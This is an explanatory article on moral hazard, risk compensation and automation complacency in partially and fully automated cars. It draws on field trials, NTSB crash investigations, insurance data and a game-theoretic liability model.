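# Moral hazard and ethical requirements when AI systems drive cars

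## What is moral hazard, and how does it arise when a car drives itself?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss if things go wrong. The term comes from insurance, where a motorist whose policy covers every scratch has little reason to park carefully. Cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves create the same problem. A driver may stop watching traffic because the car seems to manage without her. Pedestrians and other motorists may count on an automated car to brake for them, and a manufacturer may sell a system when other people bear the losses from its failures. Regulators, ethicists and engineers have responded with requirements for how such cars are designed, how safe they must be before they carry anyone, and how they are protected against hackers.

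### Who has to watch the road

How much of the driving a person can safely stop doing depends on the system in the car. The usual vocabulary for these systems comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels of automation, which differ in how the human and the system divide the driving.

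| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system, one task each | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, usually on request |
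| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

For moral hazard, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but it recognises only some of the things that can happen on a road, and the driver has to notice the rest. Carmakers and journalists call this driver assistance, but SAE uses that name only for Level 1. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather. Strictly speaking, only a car with such a system is automated. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the general public, says that up to Level 2 you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals, while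 from Level 3 you are not, even if you sit in the driver's seat.

The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can run at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 on the way home. Each level describes the role the design gives the human, whatever she actually does. SAE International notes that a driver who ignores the road while an assistance feature is on is still the driver. It describes the levels as technical rather than legal, so they do not determine who pays after a crash.

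A takeover is the passing of control from the system to the human. At Level 2 the driver may have to take over at any moment and without warning, because she is responsible for noticing that the car is drifting or has missed an obstacle. At Level 3 the system normally issues a request, and the person in the driver's seat must then drive. Until then she does not have to watch the road. She only has to stay receptive, which SAE International (2021) compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. In the ISO edition of the same standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after its request. Some takeovers come without a request. If a tyre bursts, for example, the standard treats the car's lurch as sufficient notice.

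A Level 4 system has to reach a safe condition without help, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. It may still alert the person inside that the motorway is about to end, but if she is asleep the car stops by itself. Some Level 3 systems can also do this where there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee it everywhere. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, sorts trips by why the car prompts you to drive. On some trips you will have to drive to maintain safety, and on others only to reach your destination, which is roughly the difference between Level 3 and Level 4.

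Much of what carmakers are bringing to market is just below Level 3. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a Level 2 system that will change lanes, overtake and take exits at up to 85 miles per hour with nobody touching the wheel. Mercedes-Benz had already tried Level 3 and came to "regret" rushing it, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Other companies are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen has begun tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors, which has sold a hands-free system since 2017, plans an "eyes-off" one for 2028.

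A buyer could easily confuse "hands-free" with "eyes-off" because the terms sound alike. According to *DEV* (2025), a proposal for cars that adjust their automation to the state of the driver and the traffic, the SAE levels "do little to help drivers better understand their responsibilities". A rule of thumb from Newly Possible probably helps them more: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

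### Moral hazard and its near relations

Insurers use deductibles to reduce moral hazard. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a 2020 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center by Morris, Maddalon and Miner, explains why. Without a deductible, a policyholder has no incentive to avoid scraping a car or backing it into a pole. A deductible makes her pay part of each small loss, which brings her interests closer to the insurer's.

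Economists have generalised this to any arrangement in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another who cannot see exactly what the agent does. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, trace the standard models to Bengt Holmström in 1979 and to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. In these models the result depends partly on the agent's action and partly on chance, so nobody can infer the action from the result. Driving fits this description well, because nearly all inattentive trips end without a crash and a few attentive ones end with one. An insurer who sees only the claims therefore learns little about who was watching the road. Di and colleagues list two remedies. The first is to tie the agent's pay to the result, which is roughly what a deductible does. The second is to pay for monitoring that gives some signal of the action itself, such as a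 camera pointed at the driver's eyes.

Adverse selection, which is easily confused with moral hazard, involves hidden information before a deal rather than hidden behaviour after it. If people who already text while driving are the most eager to buy driver assistance, owners of such cars will look inattentive in the statistics even though the technology has changed nobody's habits. An insurer who charges them the average premium will lose money. Background checks and tests help because they reveal information before anyone signs, but they do little about a careful driver who becomes careless later. Morris and colleagues give an example of moral hazard in health insurance that is really adverse selection, in which people sign up only when they are sick.

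Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A motorist who gets better brakes and then follows the car in front more closely gives up some of the added safety to save time. She may do this even if she would bear any loss in full, and it may be a sensible choice. Writers on traffic do not always distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019), a game-theoretic model, uses "moral hazard" to mean human drivers taking less care around automated cars than around other human drivers, which overlaps with risk compensation.

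Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because its output has come to seem reliable. It is a problem of belief and attention, and can occur without any thought about who would bear the losses. Someone whose own life is at stake can still become inattentive after a thousand uneventful trips. Complacency and moral hazard can be competing explanations of the same crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, American investigators blamed complacency, among other failures, while Morris and colleagues prefer to explain the same behaviour as moral hazard.

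### Two ways of shifting risk

The NASA paper divides the moral hazard of automated machines into two types. In type 1, risk passes from one party to another because the owner of a system puts it into use without accepting full responsibility for its malfunctions. In the paper's example, a seller knows that a drone model routinely loses navigation and communication, yet virtually guarantees its safety. A schoolboy buys the drone to film a parade, and it lands on a flute player's head. Morris and colleagues would not call this moral hazard if the seller had disclosed the known faults and sold the drone "as is", because the buyer would then have accepted the responsibility.

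That exception works between buyer and seller, but the flute player agreed to nothing. Nor does a cyclist agree to the terms on which someone else bought an automated car, and for the cyclist a disclaimer is another way of shifting the cost. The drone story also depends on what the seller knew before the sale, so it is at least partly a case of adverse selection, which the paper itself associates with type 1. A clearer example of moral hazard on the road would be a manufacturer that leaves out a backup sensor because drivers and their insurers will pay for most of the crashes it would have prevented. The paper does recognise another limit of disclosure. With machine learning, even the developer may be unable to predict how the system will misbehave, and so has nothing definite to disclose.

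In type 2, risk passes from people to the machine. People near a system find that it keeps them safe, so they come to trust it, perhaps more than they should, and take more risks. In one thought experiment, a pedestrian in New York is careful among human drivers because one of them may be distracted. Among cars that reliably stop for her, she may walk out without that care, and later she may jump in front of them to see what happens. In an anecdote from 2018, a motorist in Arizona got tired of waiting behind a hesitant Waymo car at an intersection and drove around it illegally.

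A machine cannot bear a loss, though. When the braking fails, the loss falls on some person or company, and whether "moral hazard" is the right term depends on which. The pedestrian who walks out is risking her own safety, so her boldness is mostly risk compensation, a term the paper never uses. A driver who stops watching in a residential street is also risking other people's safety, so the insurance idea applies much more strongly. Morris and colleagues fairly call their paper speculative, since it offers a way to sort cases but very little evidence of how common they are.

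### The driver's choice

The driver's incentive fits into one line. She chooses the level of care *x* that minimises

*c(x) + s · P(x) · L*

Here *c(x)* is the cost of the effort, *P(x)* the probability of a crash, *L* the total loss to everyone from a crash, and *s* the share of that loss that falls on her. More care raises the first term and lowers the second. If care can vary smoothly, she adds more until a little extra would cost her as much as it saves her, which happens when *c′(x) = −s · P′(x) · L*. The best stopping point for everyone taken together is *c′(x) = −P′(x) · L*, without the *s*, so she has a reason to stop too early whenever *s* is below 1.

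Carmakers hope to earn money by sparing drivers the effort of watching the road. In Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026), the market analyst Sam Abuelsamid expects buyers to be more willing to pay for eyes-off systems because these may free up some of the driver's time.

An invented example shows what the formula implies. The driver's only choice about care is whether to attend to the road, and attending costs her 2 dollars a trip. A crash costs 500,000 dollars in all, of which she bears a fifth, so *s* is 0.2. The car has driver assistance, which cuts the chance of a crash to a tenth whether or not she attends.

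| | Crash risk per trip, not attending | Crash risk per trip, attending | Attention saves everyone together | Attention saves the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $45.00 | $9.00 |
| With automation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $4.50 | $0.90 |

When the driver drives by hand, staying attentive takes effort she values at $2 and saves her $9, so she does it. With automation, the same effort would save her only 90 cents, so she stops. Her attention would still be worth the effort overall, because it would save everyone together $4.50. The crash risk is now 1 in 100,000, the same as when she drove attentively by hand.

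So the tenfold improvement in the machine has not reduced crashes, because the driver has stopped watching. Her own expected cost, including effort, has fallen from 3 dollars a trip to 1 dollar. The expected cost to everybody else is still 4 dollars, but it would have fallen to 40 cents if she had kept watching.

Now set *s* to 1, so that she bears the whole loss. Attention with automation then saves her the full 4.50 dollars for 2 dollars of effort, so she attends. She would do so at any share above about 44 per cent, since 2 is roughly 44 per cent of 4.50. Her share was only a fifth all along, but when she drove by hand, attention was worth so much that even a fifth of the benefit outweighed the effort. Automation lowered the value of attention until a fifth of it no longer outweighed the effort.

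If the machine improves by another factor of ten, the driver's attention saves everyone together only 45 cents. Even a driver who bore the entire loss would then rightly stop watching, so this is risk compensation without moral hazard. With these numbers, moral hazard arises when attention is worth between 2 and 10 dollars to everyone together, which is enough to justify the effort but too little to motivate a driver who receives a fifth of the benefit.

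This assumes that she knows the odds. Suppose instead that after months of smooth trips she believes the risk without attention is 1 in 500,000, when it is really 1 in 100,000. Attention then seems to save only 50 cents even if *s* is 1, so she looks away although she would bear the whole loss. Deductibles and liability rules work by raising *s*, so they can't help here, because *s* is already 1 and the error is in her estimate of *P*.

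## Do drivers stop paying attention, and is it their fault?

Many drivers pay less attention to the road when driver assistance is on, though some keep watching and others become less attentive only after a few weeks. How far they are to blame depends on the cause. A driver who picks up her phone because the car seems to be driving well could put it down, and might do so if looking away had worse consequences for her. But after an hour of watching a quiet motorway, she may miss a stopped car however serious the consequences. Much of the evidence on what drivers do comes from two month-long trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

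### A month in a Volvo

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, filmed 29 volunteers from around Boston who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks in place of their own car. The Volvo's Pilot Assist system kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver was supposed to keep a hand on the wheel. Analysts marked when the driver was doing something else that took eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's screen. They separately marked when both hands were off the wheel. The analysis covers about 139 hours of driving, all on motorway-type roads at speeds above 25 miles per hour.

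Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering active in more places, and group C drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent.

| Group | Time distracted, weeks 1–2: by hand | Weeks 1–2: Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4: by hand | Weeks 3–4: Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
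|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The press summary, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reports that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B this is true only of the second two weeks. In the first two weeks, they were less distracted with the system on. Weighted by hours driven, the distraction rate for the whole month was about 11 per cent for both groups with Pilot Assist, against about 14 per cent by hand for group A and 12 per cent for group B.

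The second-fortnight figures for these two groups also rest on very little driving. Ten people in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and ten in group B for a total of 36 minutes. Group B's jump came from roughly nine minutes of video of eating, grooming and similar tasks, while its use of electronics with the system on went down. Group C provides stronger evidence. Its nine drivers used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours and did something else for about a third of that time throughout the month.

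Nobody can say why group C was so different, because the software, the recruiting and the training had all changed. Recruiting now favoured people who drove a lot on motorways. Researchers had emphasised the system's limits when they introduced it to groups A and B, but they told group C mainly about its benefits. That alone might make a person more relaxed about looking away.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, an earlier paper on the first ten Volvo drivers, counted both handling electronics and letting go of the wheel as disengagement. After a correction to its data, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that these drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, which is the most quoted number from this research. In the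 later analysis by Reagan and colleagues, the odds of having both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight were roughly 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand, but closer to ten times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight. Both comparisons start from very low odds. Group A had its hands off the wheel for 0.5 per cent of its Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2 per cent later, and Group B hardly ever let go.

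Some of the increase in distraction may have little to do with automation. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving by hand as the month went on, perhaps because the car was no longer new to them. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* followed drivers of Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. Side tasks and system warnings both became more frequent with experience, but the increase in side tasks did not depend on the driving condition, so the researchers doubted that it came directly from relying too much on the system. Reagan and colleagues discuss another study, which measured drivers' workload before and after six weeks with a Level 2 car. After the six weeks, workload was higher with the system on than off, which suggests that supervising the system can take effort.

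### Learning the timing of the warnings

The second trial shows more clearly how people adapt. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used driver assistance like Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings.

Autopilot at that time monitored attention with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a while, the display showed a small grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, a red icon and a tone followed within about 15 seconds, and then more tones. In the last step, which the researchers call a lockout, the alarm became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip. Before the lockout,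 the driver could end the sequence by nudging the wheel or rolling a thumbwheel on it.

Drivers soon learned when the warnings would become unpleasant. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders rose by 26 per cent, from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while sequences that went beyond the first reminder fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. By the end of the month, a driver was getting a reminder about every three miles and almost always silencing it before the tone. In the seconds around first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing unrelated things each rose by 9 points. Drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a warning stopped than they had at the start.

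Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned the sequence and found "windows of opportunity" in it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blames the training rather than the drivers. He says in IIHS' summary that if you train people to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that.

The sensor measured attention poorly. In about half of the first reminders that analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. In 126 cases, a driver satisfied the sensor with another part of the body, such as a knee. The reminder appeared on the central screen, so it could take a driver's eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first reminder and 56 per cent of the time while it was showing.

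The sample was small, with only fourteen people, and they differed widely. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The analysis covers only the ten seconds before and after each warning, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip, and it includes no comparison with driving by hand. Both trials used older cars, from 2017 and 2020, which monitored attention with a sensor in the steering wheel rather than a camera on the driver's eyes.

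### Cameras and hands-free driving

Newer systems often let the driver take both hands off the wheel and use a camera to check her gaze. The evidence about them comes partly from crashes, which are a poor guide to ordinary driving. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes two crashes in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary cars with the hands-free BlueCruise system on.

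In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a driver going about 75 miles per hour at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. He had repeatedly glanced at the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. Neither he nor the car braked. Investigators found that he had relied too heavily on the automation, and that the system monitoring his attention had a weakness. A brief look at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so the system did not add up his repeated glances away.

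The second crash happened in Philadelphia a week later. The driver had been drinking, had cannabis in her blood, and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Investigators thought she had probably been using her phone as well. With so many possible causes, the crash provides little evidence of how driver assistance affects a sober person. The investigators' later tests in the same model of car are more informative. They had someone hold a phone upright in line with the road, and found that the camera system could not distinguish between looking at the phone and looking at the traffic behind it.

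In the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Pnina Gershon, who worked on both month-long trials, describes the "check behaviors" that such systems encourage, which are brief glances or touches that satisfy the monitor without bringing the driver's attention back to the road. The hands in the Teslas and the eyes in San Antonio both fit that description. A camera is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, but it too measures a sign of attention, which drivers can learn to produce without paying attention.

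### How quickly a driver can take over

Takeovers are hard to time with an assistance feature because drivers often take over without being asked. In the Tesla trial, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took on average 2.6 seconds from the start of a reminder to put one back, and that figure barely changed over the month. However, the reminders were routine, and drivers had no reason to hurry. The measurement also ends when a hand touches the wheel, and drivers need more time to understand what is happening on the road and decide what to do.

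At the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car travels about 285 feet in 2.6 seconds. The driver had a clear line of sight to the stopped Honda for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. An attentive driver would have had less than 12 seconds to react, because at night it takes time to see that a car ahead is stopped. But another driver had approached the same Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

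Even a very late reaction would have helped. The NTSB calculated that hard braking starting 146 feet before the Honda would have cut the impact speed from 74 to about 39 miles per hour. A car travelling at 74 miles per hour covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds. In rear-end crashes, the probability of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent at 74 miles per hour and below 1 per cent at 39.

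A driver who has turned to another task may not react usefully, even when she knows that something could happen. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and others in which people using driver assistance were told to watch for an unexpected failure. They took up other tasks anyway and did not recover when the failure came.

### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

Paying less attention would matter little if the car more than made up for it. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is near, clearly prevents crashes. Most cars with driver assistance also have emergency braking, so continuous steering and speed control should be judged by what they add to it.

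Insurance claims suggest that Level 2 systems add very little to the safety benefit of simpler driver aids. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, compared claims for cars of the same models with different equipment. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 with warning and braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, had 25 per cent fewer. BMW's Level 2 system, which adds automatic steering, made no further measurable difference.

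Claims data are poorly suited to this question because they include scrapes in car parks and do not record the type of road, whereas people use driver assistance mainly on motorways. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore used police reports from 17 American states to identify crashes that such systems might prevent on the roads they are meant for. The Nissan system at first looked effective. Per mile, Rogues that had it ran into the car in front 62 per cent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance equipment, while Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning but not the Nissan system did so 49 per cent less often.

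The same advantage appeared on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where few people would have had the system on, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of it. Better headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights and the advantage was largest after dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a car drifts out of its lane. She could not use the BMWs' rear-end crashes because the cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better braking system. This difference in braking also casts doubt on the apparent benefit of adaptive cruise control in the BMW claims.

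Results for other makes are similar. Cicchino cites a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free system, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways. Another analysis adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. A 2018 IIHS newsletter attributed fewer collision claims to Autopilot, but no other reduction beyond what the Model S's crash-avoidance features achieved. The crash reports that carmakers must file with the American government are also inconclusive. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the Level 2 reports, but the NTSB suspects this is largely because its cars transmit the data automatically, while other makers often do not hear of a crash.

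These studies do not show whether drivers' inattention is cancelling out a safety benefit. Under the care formula, inattention can offset the entire safety gain from a better machine, leaving the crash rate unchanged. But the rate would also stay the same if drivers were no more careless than before and automatic steering prevented hardly any crashes beyond those that emergency braking already prevents. None of the Nissan or BMW data show whether the system was on at the time of the crash. The newest of those cars is a 2019 model, so the results may not hold for systems now on sale.

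### A choice or a limit?

If inattention is moral hazard, drivers choose whether to pay attention based on the incentives they face, so higher penalties should make them more attentive, at least if they notice the penalties.

The rival explanation is that people cannot watch for long when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Lisanne Bainbridge built on such vigilance research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about control rooms and other automated plant. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the human to watch for the rare cases in which the automation fails, a task people do badly. The operator then has to step in at the most difficult moments, with skills she has had little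 chance to practise. If this explanation is right, a heavier fine might keep a driver off her phone, but it would do little to help one who is already trying to pay attention notice a stopped car after 40 quiet minutes.

The Tesla drivers' behaviour fits the incentive explanation surprisingly well. They let more of the first reminders come, which were only a nudge, but avoided the later steps, which brought noise and the loss of Autopilot. Drivers whose attention had simply failed would not get better at stopping a warning sequence just before it became unpleasant. Lockouts also fell, from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but most of them came from a single driver, so the drop may reflect only how one person learned.

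The lockout penalised drivers for answering reminders late, and they began to answer in time, but they looked away more between reminders, which carried no penalty. An economist would expect this, since workers tend to put their effort into the one part of a job their employer can measure. A longer lockout would probably make drivers respond to reminders even faster. Penalising inattention itself would require detecting it, and no carmaker has a perfect way to do that.

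The timing of the warnings does not rule out the vigilance explanation, though. Nudging in a rhythm can become as automatic as changing gear, and a driver may keep it up while her mind is elsewhere. The cameras in the trials could also pick up a driver eating or using a phone, but they would mostly miss the lapses that Mackworth studied, because a driver who stares at the road and takes in nothing looks attentive on video.

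Boredom connects the two explanations. Mueller and colleagues note that people take up other tasks partly to stay alert when driving is too dull. In the care formula, this means monitoring takes more effort the longer nothing happens. For the first ten minutes it may take almost none, and a small penalty is enough to keep a driver watching. After an hour, the penalty needed may be larger than any that exists, and beyond some point no penalty will work, even on drivers who respond to incentives.

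Moral hazard has difficulty explaining why drivers stop paying attention, because they are in the car themselves. Full insurance can cover a dent, but it can't undo a driver's death. Tesla drivers using Autopilot died in crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Mountain View, California, in 2018. If a driver expects to bear most of the loss herself, looking away is better described as risk compensation if she has judged the odds correctly, and as a mistake if she has not.

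Many drivers seem to be mistaken about what their cars can do. *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (Automotive Fleet, 2022) reports an IIHS survey in which 53 per cent of Super Cruise users and 42 per cent of Autopilot users, but only 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users, said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. None of these cars could drive itself. A driver who believes that hers can does not think she is risking anyone's life, so the threat of higher damages after a crash she considers impossible will do little to change her behaviour.

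Still, the driver's own danger does not eliminate moral hazard, because she is often the best-protected person in the crash. The two Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia had minor injuries, while the three people who died were the drivers of the stationary cars. Two crashes don't show what happens on average, but the reason for the difference is clear. A modern car protects its occupants well in a frontal collision, while someone in an old car hit from behind at 70 miles per hour is in much greater danger, and a pedestrian has no protection.

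### The crash in Tempe

The best-known case for testing these explanations is a crash on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a professional operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to Morris and colleagues, the operator spent 36 per cent of the drive watching a television show on her phone.

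The NTSB's investigators identified six failures. One was the operator's distraction. If she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to see and avoid the pedestrian. The investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, since it had no system for keeping its operators attentive on long, dull drives.

Morris and colleagues disagree that the operator simply paid too little attention, which they argue would imply that she cared more about entertainment than about human lives. They think it more likely that she had shifted the risk to the machine. The car had driven well and she had rarely had to intervene, so her trust grew until she felt "insured against loss" and free to look elsewhere.

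This is unfair to the idea of complacency, which doesn't require indifference to other people's lives. It requires only that the machine has come to seem reliable, which is what Morris and colleagues describe. Feeling safe doesn't mean that someone else has agreed to bear the loss, and they describe no such agreement. They also don't say what consequences the operator expected to face after a crash. They offer no evidence, such as a change in her behaviour when the penalties changed, that would distinguish their reading from the investigators'.

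The operator's job provides a more convincing case for moral hazard. Uber paid her to watch the road but did not check that she did, so she was an agent whose effort her employer did not see, and pedestrians in Tempe carried much of the risk. Moral hazard also explains her phone use better than a limit on attention alone does. Fatigue from long monitoring may explain why an operator misses a figure at the edge of the headlights. It makes watching a television show more tempting, but does not by itself explain why she would start one.

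### What follows for blame

Arizona held the operator criminally responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The Uber operator was surely partly to blame, because nearly anybody can leave a phone in a bag, even if perfect monitoring of a reliable machine for hours is impossible. The limits of attention excuse only lapses that effort could not have prevented. A private driver who has learned that she can type for ten seconds between the car's reminders to pay attention is also partly to blame, because her timing shows she knows she is supposed to be watching. If she cannot keep watching with the system on, she can switch it off and drive, which the Uber operator was less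 free to do because she was at work.

Other drivers in these studies did less wrong, or nothing wrong. A Tesla driver who watched the road with one hand resting on the wheel, and tugged it whenever the icon appeared, was paying attention and putting up with a bad sensor. Someone who drifts off after an hour of watching the road has failed at a task that people are known to be bad at. The man in San Antonio is harder to judge. He was looking for a charging station, a driving-related task, on a screen the manufacturer had installed for such purposes. But he kept looking away at 75 miles per hour, at night, with his hands off the wheel, and glancing at the road every few seconds was not enough to drive safely.

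Even if a driver is to blame, the company that gave her the task can be too. Uber could have watched its operators or put a second person in the car. A carmaker that knows roughly when its customers will stop watching can change how the car responds. Several of the remedies are design changes. For example, the survey in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that it may help to keep the system on while the driver steers along with it. A company that leaves the task as it is and relies on a line in the manual has also made a choice, with more time to consider it than the driver had.

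## Do other road users take more risks around automated cars?

Game theory predicts that drivers and pedestrians will take more risks around automated cars, and the few observations from real roads partly support this. Motorists typically leave a smaller gap when they pull in ahead of a Waymo robotaxi than when they pull in ahead of a human driver, but the data do not show whether they are exploiting the car.

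### Lawmaker, manufacturer and driver

Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley of Columbia University built the most detailed model of this problem in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*. In their model, human-driven cars and fully automated cars meet at random. If 30 per cent of cars are automated, 49 per cent of encounters are between two human drivers, 42 per cent between a human driver and an automated car, and 9 per cent between two automated cars.

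Each party chooses a level of care. A human driver chooses how attentively to drive, while the manufacturer of an automated car sets the quality of its sensors before the car goes on the road. More care on either side makes a crash both less likely and less severe.

The lawmaker moves first, setting one standard of care for human drivers and another for automated cars. It aims to minimise social cost, which is all spending on precautions plus all crash losses. The model's only manufacturer then chooses sensors to minimise their cost plus the crash losses it will have to pay. It pays the whole loss when two of its cars collide and part of the loss when one collides with a human driver. Human drivers move last. Each knows whether the other car is automated and chooses how careful to be, minimising the effort of care plus her share of the expected loss.

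The rule for dividing the loss is comparative negligence, under which each party pays according to how far it fell short of due care. In a crash between a human driver and an automated car, the human's share is

*s_H = (σ_H / c_H) / (σ_H / c_H + σ_A / c_A)*

where *c* is the care each side took and *σ* is the standard the law sets for it. If the standards are equal and the car took three times as much care as the driver, she pays three quarters of the loss. If the lawmaker doubles the standard for humans, she pays six sevenths. Unlike ordinary negligence law, this formula makes a party pay something even if it met its standard, because the authors wanted it to cover crashes in which nobody was negligent.

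The paper's broad definition of moral hazard covers any road user who takes less care because other people take more or the road has become safer, regardless of who bears the loss. Under equal standards, a driver bears half the loss when she collides with an equally careful human, and more than half when she collides with an automated car that took more care than she did. If she relaxes around automated cars, she does so because a crash has become less likely and less severe, even though she would bear a larger share of the loss. Most economists would call that risk compensation. Some moral hazard in the insurance sense remains because she never bears the whole loss, but that was already true when everyone drove by hand.

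### What the model predicts

In the base case, the law holds human drivers and automated cars to the same standard. As the share of automated cars grows, the manufacturer pays for more crashes, so it buys better sensors. Human drivers respond by taking less care around its cars. Both trends reverse slightly once automated cars make up about 70 per cent of traffic. Few human drivers are left by then and the roads are safer, so the manufacturer saves more by buying somewhat cheaper sensors than it pays for the extra crashes.

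Total crashes and social cost keep falling as automated cars make up more of the traffic, so human drivers' carelessness cancels only part of the safety gain. Crashes between human drivers and automated cars become more common at first and peak when each makes up about half of traffic, which is when they meet most often. Human drivers remain as careful with each other as before, but only because the model assumes that behaviour in one kind of encounter never affects another. Real drivers might well become careless around robotaxis and then drive the same way around other people.

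The authors also varied the assumptions:

| Change from the base case | Care of automated cars | Human drivers' care towards them | Effect on crashes and social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors become cheaper | Higher | Lower | Both fall |
| Manufacturer gives more weight to collisions between its own cars | Higher | Lower | Both fall |
| Manufacturer cares mainly about the cost of sensors | Much lower | Much higher | Both are worse while automated cars are under about 40% of traffic |
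| Automated cars get separate lanes | Lower | They no longer meet | More crashes below a 60% share, but lower social cost throughout |

The result for separate lanes is surprising because separation prevents every collision between a person and an automated car. It arises because the manufacturer then has to worry only about collisions between its own cars, and it buys much poorer sensors while there are few of those cars on the road. Social cost still falls because it also includes the money spent on precautions.

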